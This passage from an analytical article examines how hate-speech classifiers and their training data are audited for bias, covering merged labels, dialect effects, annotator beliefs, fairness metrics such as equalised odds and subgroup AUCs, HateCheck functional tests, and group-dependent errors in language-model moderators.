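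The PwC model is therefore mainly a detector of offensive language, and its reported recall of 87% is weak evidence of how well it detects hate speech. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the full dataset, about 143 of its 2,502 hateful tweets were originally labelled hate speech. The classifier missed about 337 hateful tweets, so it could have missed all 143 and still produced the published figures. It probably didn't, because many of those tweets contain strong slurs, but the assessment doesn't rule it out.

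Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier that kept the three categories apart. Its overall precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90 hid much lower figures for hate speech, where precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. The PwC assessors could have produced a similar breakdown by looking up the original labels of their test tweets, all of which are public.

A platform that bans all offensive language could reasonably merge the hateful and offensive labels, as long as nobody calls the result a hate-speech classifier. Davidson and colleagues had warned that merging them would wrongly make many people look like hate speakers. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) still merges them "for simplicity". *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) does the same in its two-class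 experiments, although it also runs a version with the three original labels. *HateCheck* instead puts the offensive tweets in the non-hateful class. So 83% of the same 24,783 tweets count as hateful in some studies and 6% in others, and scores from the two groups of studies can't be compared.

### Which groups the hateful tweets mention

Singh and colleagues first checked for bias by counting identity terms, but they published these counts only as percentages. The table below uses the inferred class sizes to convert the percentages for the five most informative terms into numbers of tweets.

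| Term | Hateful tweets | Not-hateful tweets | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| queer | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| gay | 87 | 15 | 85% |
| white | 301 | 66 | 82% |
| black | 151 | 59 | 72% |
| muslim | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| All training tweets | 22,518 | 11,702 | 66% |

The counts support the team's warning about false positives on "gay" and "white", and the counts for "queer" are even more lopsided. Only 15 tweets in the training data used "gay" without a hateful label, so the model had few examples from which to learn that the word is usually harmless. "Muslim" and the seven terms left out of the table each appear in fewer than ten tweets, too few to support any conclusion.

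Counts like these can't show whether the tweets attack gay people. Some of the 87 may be harmless tweets that also contain a swear word, since the merged label covers swearing as well as attacks. Only 102 tweets in the training set contain the word, so an auditor could read them all.

The team's second method used software that finds references to religions, and it produced a more doubtful result.

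| | Share of hateful tweets | Share of not-hateful tweets | Approximate number hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | 0.10% | 0.15% | 22 or 23 of about 40 |
| Christianity | 0.07% | 0.24% | 15 or 16 of about 44 |

Singh and colleagues read this as a bias in the data concerning Islam, because references to Islam made up a larger share of the hateful tweets than references to Christianity did. They are right about the shares, but the difference is about seven tweets in a training set of more than 34,000. Tweets that mention either religion are also hateful less often than the average tweet, at about 56% for Islam and 36% for Christianity, against 66% overall. A model that learned only from these counts would treat a mention of Islam as slight evidence that a tweet is not hateful.

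There may still be a real difference between the two religions. If there were none, a gap of this size would occur by chance 4% to 9% of the time, depending on how the published percentages were rounded. That might justify collecting more examples, but it is weak evidence of bias.

The figures for gender involve thousands of tweets, so chance is much less of a concern. References to women appear in 12.28% of hateful tweets and references to men in 11.51%, from which the team again inferred a bias, this time concerning women. But about 67% of the tweets that mention women are hateful, which is close to the average for the whole set, compared with 56% of those that mention men. Men are therefore the unusual group, because tweets that mention them are harmless more often than one would expect. A classifier could still learn to treat the sexes differently from this data, but an engineer who tried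 to fix that by removing hateful tweets about women would be correcting the wrong imbalance.

In both cases the team compared what share of the tweets labelled hateful mention each group. That share depends partly on how often people mention the group. Comparing the percentage of a group's mentions that are hateful with the percentage for all tweets is a better guide to what a classifier will learn.

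A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data won't expose these problems. Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, warn that such a test set probably has the same skew in its identity terms as the training set. They use it to measure accuracy, but to measure bias they build a separate set of sentences that places every group in the same contexts.

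### Dialect

A dataset can also be biased against people its texts never mention. African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. Some of its everyday expressions look rude to outsiders. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday".

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE, then compared these estimates with the labels in the Davidson data. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.42 for "offensive" and −0.06 for "hate speech". So labellers were much more likely to call tweets in AAE offensive, but no more likely to call them hate speech.

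This makes the merging of labels in the PwC data more serious. In the Davidson part of the data, the merged class contains every tweet not labeled "neither". Since "neither" has a correlation of −0.41 with AAE, the merged class must have a correlation of +0.41. Merging therefore turned a label that had almost nothing to do with dialect into one closely tied to it. The PwC team did not test for dialect, and counting identity terms would not have revealed the problem.

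A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the Davidson data learned this pattern. Among tweets that the labellers had not called offensive, it flagged 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users. Yet its accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94% against 88%, probably because most of the AAE tweets in the data are labelled offensive, so a classifier that nearly always guesses "offensive" for them is usually right. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier served AAE speakers better.

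The team also ran the classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, it gave tweets by African American authors a 20% probability of being offensive and tweets by white authors 13.5%. Calling this difference bias requires assuming that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), whose lead author led the work on the Davidson dataset, also reports systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets it examined.

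An experiment with labellers avoids the assumption, because each group judges the same tweets. Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to separate groups of crowd workers and asked whether each tweet could offend anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when the workers saw only the text. The share fell to 33.1% when they also learned the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Answers about whether the workers themselves were offended changed less. The share of "yes" answers fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the information about race, but information about dialect had no clear effect.

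The experiment shows that adding a line to the instructions, which takes very little effort, can change the labels by around ten percentage points. It doesn't prove that the new labels are more accurate. Some workers may have held back so as not to seem prejudiced, as the paper notes, and three-quarters of all the workers were white. Auditors should therefore ask for the exact instructions and any information the labellers saw about each text's author.

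### Who the labellers were

Neither the Davidson paper nor the OLID paper describes its crowd workers' backgrounds, which is normal in this field. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (Wong, 2024) reviewed the training data of 48 hate-speech detection systems published between 2016 and 2020. About a third relied on anonymous crowd workers, and only one came with both a discussion of its possible problems and a detailed profile of its labellers.

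The missing information matters because labels vary with the beliefs of the people who give them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and then asked about their own views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Conservatives also rated them as less racist (−0.44), while people who believed that hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53).

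In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. This setup is closer to how developers build a real dataset. The links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts went in the same direction as in the first study but were much weaker. Conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

The researchers had expected white labellers to find AAE posts more offensive than Black labellers did, but they found no difference in either study. Hiring more Black labellers may therefore not be enough alone to fix a biased dataset. An auditor who accepted a table of the labellers' races as sufficient documentation would also miss much of what affects the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends that dataset creators also ask labellers a few short questions about their attitudes and publish the results.

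These studies asked for people's own reactions, while the Davidson workers had a definition to follow. A definition should reduce the effect of personal beliefs, but it evidently doesn't eliminate that effect, given the link with dialect in the Davidson labels. All the participants were American, so the results may not carry over to other countries.

### Should disagreement be averaged out or kept?

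Most dataset creators treat disagreement among labellers as noise. They assume that each text has a correct label, that tired or careless labellers sometimes miss it, and that a vote among several labellers recovers it. There are good reasons for this view. Labellers do skim, as the complaint about the team name shows, and the OLID team used test questions to exclude unreliable ones. A platform also has to decide whether to remove a post, and users can reasonably expect it to apply the same rule to everyone.

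Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, argue against assuming there is a single correct label. If three labellers all agree that cats are better than dogs, their agreement reflects only their preferences. Agreement about hate speech is often very low, yet researchers still reduce the votes to one label and treat it as the truth. The paper proposes narrower definitions tied to a particular place and group, and rating scales instead of yes-or-no questions. *Annotators with Attitudes* also calls majority votes inadequate and suggests training models to predict how labels vary between people.

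Adding more labellers has different effects under the two views. Suppose each labeller has a 10% chance of making a careless mistake. A majority of three will be wrong only about 3% of the time, and adding labellers reduces this further. Suppose instead that 60% of the available labellers consider an AAE expression offensive and 40%, who know the dialect, do not. A majority of three will call it offensive 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. More votes make the label more consistent but less likely to reflect the minority's view, which in this case is better informed.

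An auditor can often tell whether labellers disagreed out of carelessness by checking whether the disagreement follows a pattern. If labellers who know a dialect regularly vote differently from those who don't, carelessness is a poor explanation. This check requires the individual votes and some information about who cast them. Hugging Face's *hate speech offensive* page, which hosts the Davidson dataset, lists how many workers chose each category for every tweet, but not who they were.

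A platform that keeps each labeller's vote can still train on the majority label, send posts that divided the labellers to a human reviewer, or give more weight to votes from the people a post targets. Even someone who thinks most disagreement is noise therefore has a strong reason to keep the votes. *Annotators with Attitudes* doesn't settle the harder question of whose votes should count for more.

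### When a language model does the labelling

Developers can also label data automatically. *SOLID* did this in 2020 with a semi-supervised method, in which models trained on a small hand-labelled dataset label a much larger one. Any bias in the small dataset can then spread to the large one. A large language model can label text without any hand-labelled examples.

The auditor's questions about labellers also apply to such a model. The prompt serves as the instructions, and the closest thing to a labeller's background is the model's version and training, along with any role the prompt assigns it. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) studies these roles by giving language models different personas and having them judge posts from three existing datasets.

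The study's choice of posts shows how older labels still shape newer research. It takes from the Davidson data all 20,620 tweets labelled "hate speech" or "offensive", and 93% of these are labelled "offensive". If a model given a persona classifies one of these tweets as not hate speech, its answer may well match the original label. The study also uses a dataset labelled by people in five English-speaking countries, from which it keeps only the 365 posts that all five countries considered hate speech. This gives a firmer standard to compare the models with, but it leaves out the posts on which the countries disagreed, where a persona would probably make the most difference.

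A language model that gives the same answer every time will also produce perfect agreement, even if its answers are wrong. An auditor would learn more by comparing a sample of the model's labels, including labels for posts in different dialects, with the separate votes of people who know those dialects and of people whom such posts often target.

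## How is unequal treatment of groups measured?

Lopsided training data gives an auditor a reason to suspect a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier behaves. To find that out, the auditor sorts test comments by group and compares the scores or errors. Tweets don't have a box for sex or religion, as a loan application may, so the auditor has to work out the groups from the wording.

### Finding groups in a text

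For gender, Singh and colleagues looked up each word in a list of identity terms such as pronouns and professions. For religion, they used named-entity recognition, in which a model picks out names in a text and assigns each one a type. Their software, spaCy, has a single type for nationalities, religions and political groups, so someone still has to separate the religions from the other two.

The paper's examples show that a comment can count as a reference to a group even if it relates to that group only loosely. One comment, which likens Antifa to the SS and adds that Hitler got Muslims on his side, counts as a reference to Islam and, because of the word "he", to men. Another, about students at a Catholic school who mock their own football team, counts as a reference to Christianity.

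Word lists also match terms used in a different sense, such as "white" in "white wine", and miss groups that a writer refers to without naming. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) give "same-sex marriage" as an example of an indirect reference in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The team, from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the moderation tool Perspective, had crowd workers record which groups each of 450,000 comments referred to. This method is slow and expensive, but it catches indirect references.

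A more serious problem is that an auditor who relies on a list of neutral terms won't find attacks that name their target only by a slur. The auditor's estimate of how often the classifier misses abuse may therefore leave out much of the worst abuse.

Even random mistakes in identifying which group a comment is about tend to hide bias. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless comments about Muslims and 5% of other harmless comments. If 30% of the harmless comments that the software labels as being about Muslims are really about something else, the auditor will measure a flagging rate of 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5% for that group, and the gap will shrink from 15 percentage points to 10.5.

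All these methods find the group that a comment mentions, which may not be the writer's own group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) chose this approach in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* because information about authors and readers is often unavailable. They call a model biased if it performs better on comments about some groups than others.

They use "fairness" only for the effects of using the model. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If a site removes high-scoring comments, people who want to discuss gay topics are at a disadvantage. If it reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments appear later. If it reviews the comments and then publishes them all at once, the bias may not affect writers.

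### Four definitions of equal treatment

Researchers have defined equal treatment in several ways, mostly for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. In the table below, *A* is the group a comment mentions, *Y* = 1 means the comment is hateful, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the classifier flags it. Each definition requires a probability to be the same for every group *a*.

| Definition | What must be equal | Who is worse off if it isn't |
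|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(*Ŷ* = 1 ∣ *A* = *a*), the share of comments flagged | People who write about the group flagged more often, rightly or wrongly |
| Equal opportunity | P(*Ŷ* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*), the recall | Targets whose abusers the classifier misses more often |
| Equalised odds | P(*Ŷ* = 1 ∣ *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0, the recall and the false positive rate | Those targets, and also writers of harmless comments |
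| Predictive parity | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*), the precision | Writers about the group whose flagged comments are more often harmless |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) gives a stricter version of predictive parity, in which the share of unflagged comments that are harmless must also be equal across groups.

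"Equal opportunity" is easy to misread in an audit of hate-speech detection because its meaning depends on which class is positive. Hardt and colleagues think of *Y* = 1 as the outcome that people want, such as repaying a loan or getting into college. For people who write comments, that outcome is not being flagged. If an auditor therefore treats "harmless" as the positive class, equal opportunity requires harmless comments to be wrongly flagged at equal rates across groups, which protects writers instead of the targets of hate speech. The PwC paper's definition refers only to a "positive class", so a claim that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity means little unless the auditor specifies that class.

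An invented example shows how far the definitions can disagree.

| | Comments about Muslims | Comments about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments (flagged) | 300 (240) | 100 (80) |
| Harmless comments (flagged) | 700 (70) | 900 (45) |
| Share flagged | 31% | 12.5% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Precision | 77% | 64% |

Recall is the same, so equal opportunity holds for hateful comments. Equalised odds fails because the classifier is twice as likely to flag a harmless comment if it is about Muslims. Yet precision is higher for comments about Muslims, only because a larger share of them are hateful. An auditor who looked only at precision would conclude that the classifier treats comments about Muslims better. When the share of hateful comments differs between groups, a classifier that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy all four definitions at once.

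The classifier also fails statistical parity here, but so would a perfect classifier, which would flag 30% and 10%. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and also point out that a bad classifier can pass. For example, it could flag real attacks on Christians and an equal share of randomly chosen comments about Muslims.

The other three definitions depend on the labels. A classifier whose predictions always match the labels satisfies equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues count as an advantage. This can be a weakness with hate-speech data, because if labellers called harmless tweets in African American English offensive, a classifier that copied them perfectly would still pass. Hardt and colleagues also show that two situations can produce identical statistics even though people might judge their fairness differently, so the statistics alone can't show why a gap exists or whether it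 is unfair.

### Comparing scores without choosing a threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold, which a platform can change at any time. The AUC, the chance that a hateful comment scores higher than a harmless one, avoids this problem. But calculating it separately for each group can hide a serious bias, as these invented scores show.

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about gay people | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.60 |
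| All other comments | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.30, 0.10 |

Within each row the ranking is perfect, so both AUCs are 1. But any threshold low enough to catch the hateful comment at 0.65 also flags the harmless comment about gay people at 0.70.

Dixon and colleagues proposed a "pinned" AUC, calculated on comments about one group mixed with an equal number from the whole dataset. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later warned in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that this measure can hide bias unless testers carefully control the share of toxic comments in each group. Real data rarely meets that condition. In Jigsaw's labelled data, 28% of comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

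Borkan and colleagues therefore use three AUCs. They write *D*<sub>g</sub><sup>+</sup> and *D*<sub>g</sub><sup>−</sup> for the toxic and non-toxic comments about group *g*, and *D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup> for the toxic and non-toxic comments in the rest of the data, which they call the background.

- **Subgroup AUC** = AUC(*D*<sub>g</sub><sup>−</sup> + *D*<sub>g</sub><sup>+</sup>) measures how well the classifier separates the two classes within the group. It is 1 in the example.
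- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) = AUC(*D*<sup>+</sup> + *D*<sub>g</sub><sup>−</sup>) compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the background. A low value points to false positives. In the example the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the value is 0.75.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) = AUC(*D*<sup>−</sup> + *D*<sub>g</sub><sup>+</sup>) compares toxic comments about the group with harmless ones from the background. A low value points to missed abuse. It is 1 in the example.

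On 77,000 template sentences, the first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The BPSN figure means that a harmless sentence containing the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time.

Harmless comments about a group can also score too high without upsetting this order. To measure this, Borkan and colleagues compare their scores with those of other harmless comments. For "black", the BPSN AUC was 0.99, yet harmless sentences containing the word outscored other harmless sentences about 76% of the time. This might not matter to a platform that uses one well-chosen threshold, but it would to one that uses the scores to order a review queue.

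The models looked worse on real comments than on templates, with lower values and more variation between groups. A good result on simple template sentences is therefore weak evidence that a classifier handles real comments well.

### What the PwC team found in real tweets

Singh and colleagues found 501 references to men and 442 to women in the comments they tested. They published the classifier's average scores:

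| | Mentions women | Mentions men |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| Hateful comments | 85.6% | 80.4% |

The classifier separates hateful from non-hateful comments somewhat better when a comment mentions women. But this compares different comments, and the hateful ones about women may simply contain cruder insults. Average scores also don't show how many comments are misclassified at a given threshold.

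To compare error rates, the auditor needs enough comments. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard approximation for the number needed per group to tell two error rates, *ε*<sub>1</sub> and *ε*<sub>2</sub>, apart:

*N* = ½ × [(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) / (arcsin √*ε*<sub>1</sub> − arcsin √*ε*<sub>2</sub>)]²

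The auditor chooses the two *z* values according to how sure they want to be. Common choices are 1.96, for a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of finding one that does. For false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the two arcsines are 0.3218 and 0.3977, so *N* = ½ × (2.80 / 0.0759)², or about 680 harmless comments per group.

The 501 and 442 references in the PwC test include both hateful and harmless comments. If the test tweets mention men and women as often as the training tweets do, only about 225 harmless ones mention men and 150 mention women. With samples this small, an auditor could reliably distinguish a rate of 10% only from one of about 20% or more. At its overall false positive rate of about 8%, the classifier would wrongly flag only about 12 of the 150 tweets about women, so a few unusual tweets could create or hide a gap. The same calculation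 gives about five test tweets that mention Islam and five that mention Christianity, which is too few to compare the two groups.

This problem is common. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, concludes that the datasets then in use for measuring specific biases were large enough to identify only the most egregious ones. For example, if a system appears five percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, calling it biased with 95% confidence would take 11,903 sentences, almost four times the size of the largest such dataset.

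That number is so high mainly because the calculation assumes the greatest possible variance. With error rates of 10% and 15%, Ethayarajh's formula gives about 1,570 comments in total, not far from the 1,360 in two groups of 680. Ethayarajh recommends publishing a confidence interval with every measured gap, since a gap of zero in a small sample doesn't rule out bias.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose using *N*, the number of samples a tester needs to detect a gap, as a measure of bias. A smaller *N* means a more biased classifier. By this measure, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts about one group and 6% about another is more biased than one with rates of 10% and 15%, because its gap takes fewer comments to detect (about 180 per group). This makes sense if relative differences matter most, but either gap means 50,000 extra wrongful flags per million harmless posts about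 the group flagged more often.

### Swapping the group

An auditor can change only the group named in each comment and check whether the classifier's output changes, rather than compare different comments. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that treat "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services also often rely on such identity terms.

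The PwC team swapped the gendered words in every comment that had any. It said the classifier "favoured" an identity if a harmless comment scored lower with that identity, or if a hateful comment scored higher. By this definition, the classifier favoured the female version of 55.9% of the comments and the male version of 43.4%. For the other 0.7%, the two versions' scores were the same to four decimal places.

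With several hundred comments, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so the classifier probably reacts to gender. But the percentages reflect only the direction of each change, not its size. In one published example, an insult about a "guy" scored 0.9811, and the same insult about a "gal" scored 0.9891. This pair counts as much towards the 55.9% as one with a large difference, although hardly any platform would treat the two versions differently. "Gal" is also a much rarer word than "guy", which could affect the score by itself.

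The percentages also combine harmless and hateful comments, so readers can't tell whether the results are better for women because the classifier is less likely to flag harmless comments about them or because it is more likely to catch insults.

Swapping one identity term for another can change more than the group a comment mentions. Garg and colleagues point out that "black power" and "white power" are not equivalent, and a good classifier should score them differently. Swapping terms that have several meanings can also produce nonsense, as when a program turns "go straight home" into "go gay home". Leaving out toxic comments avoids many of these unequal pairs, but the PwC team included hateful comments in its swaps.

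### A formula that cancels out the bias

The PwC team also wrote template sentences, some adapted from those of Dixon and colleagues. A harmless one is "I am a Muslim person, ask me anything", and a hateful one calls a group gross and terrible. Templates solve the shortage of tweets about religion, though they may not resemble what people post. These were the average scores:

| | Islam | Christianity | Men | Women |
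|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences | 15.6% | 11.2% | 12.9% | 13.4% |
| Hateful sentences | 67.9% | 63.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% |

Sentences about Islam score 4.4 points higher than those about Christianity in both classes. The gender gaps are only 0.5 and 0.2 points. Singh and colleagues rightly concluded from the averages that the model tends to treat all talk of Islam as more hateful. They then reduced each comparison to a single number, which they call counterfactual bias:

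*CB* = Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>) × *g*(*y*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the score of sentence *i* about the reference group, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the average score of the same sentence about the other groups. The factor *g* is +1 for a hateful sentence and −1 for a harmless one. A positive total means the classifier favours the reference group.

The average scores show what happens with one sentence of each class:

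| Reference group | Harmless sentence | Hateful sentence | Total | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam | (0.156 − 0.112) × −1 = −0.044 | (0.679 − 0.635) × 1 = +0.044 | 0 | −0.0067 |
| Men | (0.129 − 0.134) × −1 = +0.005 | (0.574 − 0.572) × 1 = +0.002 | +0.007 | +0.0737 |

For Islam, the two gaps get opposite signs and almost cancel. The team interpreted the small remainder as a slight preference for Christianity. For men, both gaps are small but get the same sign, so they add up. The published number for gender is therefore 11 times as large as the one for religion, although each religion gap is about nine times as large as the larger of the two gender gaps.

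The published gender result is also about ten times the total for one pair of sentences, because the formula adds the differences without dividing by the number of sentences. If the team used equal numbers of harmless and hateful templates, the rounded averages imply between 9 and 14 of each. Doubling the number of templates would double the result even if the classifier stayed the same.

Dixon and colleagues also add up gaps, in a measure called the false positive equality difference. It is the sum over all identity terms *t* of |*FPR* − *FPR*<sub>t</sub>|, where *FPR* is the overall false positive rate and *FPR*<sub>t</sub> is the rate for sentences containing the term. Their original model scored 74.13 on about 50 terms. A single model's total can't exceed about 50 if the rates run from 0 to 1, so 74.13 either covers all ten versions the team trained or is in percentage points. The average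 gap per term, which would have been clearer to report, is about 15 points in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

The signs in the PwC formula reflect the value judgement that a higher score on an attack benefits the people it targets. There is a good case for this, because a platform that acts on the scores is more likely to remove an attack on Muslims if it scores higher. Someone who thought that leaving up an attack was exactly as bad as wrongly removing a harmless comment might accept that the two gaps offset each other.

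But they affect different people. A Muslim who wants to talk about her faith gains nothing from the removal of an attack on somebody else. Suppose a classifier added 0.3 to the score of every sentence that mentions Muslims. The higher scores on attacks wouldn't show that it was better at recognizing attacks, because harmless sentences about Islam would go up by the same amount. Yet with equal numbers of harmless and hateful sentences, the formula would give exactly zero.

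The result also depends on the mix of templates. With ten harmless and 20 hateful sentences at the average scores above, the total for Islam would be −0.44 + 0.88 = +0.44, and the auditor could report that the same classifier favours Islam. Publishing the average gap for each class separately would avoid all of these problems and let readers decide how to weigh the two harms.

### HateCheck's functional tests

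*HateCheck* uses templates much more systematically. It bases its choice of tests on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes an attack to object to it.

The result was 29 tests. Eighteen of them each cover one kind of hateful sentence, such as threats, slurs or insults with spaces added between the letters. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants". The sentences cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the sentence was dropped, along with others from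 the same template. The creators left out humour because people disagree too much about when a joke is hateful.

They tried the 3,728 sentences on four classifiers. One was BERT, a language model that they trained further on the Davidson tweets, and another was Perspective as it stood in December 2020. These are some of the shares that each got right:

| Test | BERT trained on Davidson tweets | Perspective |
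|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87% | 100% |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 21% | 84% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 40% | 28% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 13% | 4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 27% | 16% |
| All sentences | 63% | 77% |

A program that flagged every sentence would get 69% of them right, which is better than BERT. The results of individual tests are more informative than overall accuracy, because an engineer who sees that a classifier fails on negation knows what kind of examples to add to the training data.

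BERT classified 35% of sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. A likely cause is that the Davidson labellers tended to call sexist slurs merely offensive. The "offensive" label counts as non-hateful in *HateCheck* but apparently as hateful in the PwC data, which may be why the PwC classifier gave hateful comments about women higher scores than hateful comments about men.

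A classifier can be equally accurate for every group and still perform poorly for all of them. Perspective classified about 80% of the sentences correctly for every group, but about 77% of the sentences in this comparison are hateful, so flagging every sentence would be almost as accurate.

A bad result shows a specific weakness in the classifier, but a good one shows only that the weakness didn't appear on these short sentences. *HateCheck* describes claiming more than that as a misuse. Language also limits what the tests cover. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends them to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

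### When the reasons change with the group

Large language models do far better on these tests. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese companies (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). Each model had a balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of hateful and harmless sentences classified correctly) above 95%. Wang and Song then looked for differences between the seven groups, using the 421 *HateCheck* templates that are identical for all of them.

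They calculated an excess error for each group *g*:

Δ<sub>g</sub> = average over templates *t* of (*e*<sub>tg</sub> − average of *e*<sub>th</sub> over the other six groups *h*)

Here *e*<sub>tg</sub> is 1 if the model misclassifies the version of template *t* that names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. A template that the model misclassifies for every group adds nothing to the excess, while one that it misclassifies only for women counts fully towards the excess for women.

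The model Hy4 Preview missed 32 of 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%, but only about 1.5% of the same sentences about other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women.

Each model also had to give a reason for its answer. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech on the grounds that it targeted a group. When the sentence was about women, the reason Hy4 gave was that it expressed personal dislike of a specific individual. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates they compared for Hy4. The count is approximate because they used a program that searched the reasons for set phrases. They also acknowledge that a model's stated reason may differ from what produced its answer, but the stated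 reason is what a human moderator would read.

Some of these differences may be defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a group, so a threat against "that woman" is less clearly an attack on women in general. But this doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

To try to reduce the unequal treatment, Wang and Song added *HateCheck*'s definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and chance could explain both changes. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's generated explanations cited that omission as the reason for letting attacks on immigrants through. Checking only that the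 prompt contained a good definition would have missed both problems.

The study used short artificial sentences and included no Western models, so the size of the gaps may differ in other systems or on real posts.

Wrongful flags followed a different pattern. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 wrongful flags on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes for only some groups. Wang and Song therefore attribute most of the original gap to the make-up of the test. That explains the number, but flagging reclaimed slurs still silences the people who use them, and a test that keeps only sentences available for every group does not measure that harm.

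## Do embedding tests and explanation tools add reliable evidence?

Comparing a classifier's scores can show that it treats groups differently, but not why. To look for causes, Singh and colleagues tested the classifier's word vectors for bias and used two software tools, LIME and SHAP, to estimate which words drive its scores.

### Measuring bias in word vectors

Words used in similar contexts get similar word vectors, or embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If writers often use "miserable" in the same contexts as the name of a group, the two vectors end up closer together.

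The PwC team took 501 words that should have no special link to any group, such as "admirable" and "miserable". It also took lists of words for groups, such as "mosque" and "imam" for Islam and "church" and "gospel" for Christianity. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each neutral word, average its cosine similarity to all the words on a group's list.
2. Take the difference between the two groups' averages, ignoring the sign.
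3. Average these differences over all the neutral words.

Here is an invented example with three neutral words:

| Neutral word | Average similarity to Islam list | Average similarity to Christianity list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| admirable | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| miserable | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| violent | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The bias score is (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.06. Ethnicity has three groups, so the team averaged the scores for every pair of groups. It also calculated a version that squares the differences, so large ones count for more. Religion scored as the most biased attribute on both measures.

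Step 2 drops the sign, so the score can't show which group has the worse associations. Swapping the two columns would still give 0.06. The score would also be 0.06 if the Islam list were 0.06 less similar to every neutral word, pleasant or unpleasant, which would not be a stereotype.

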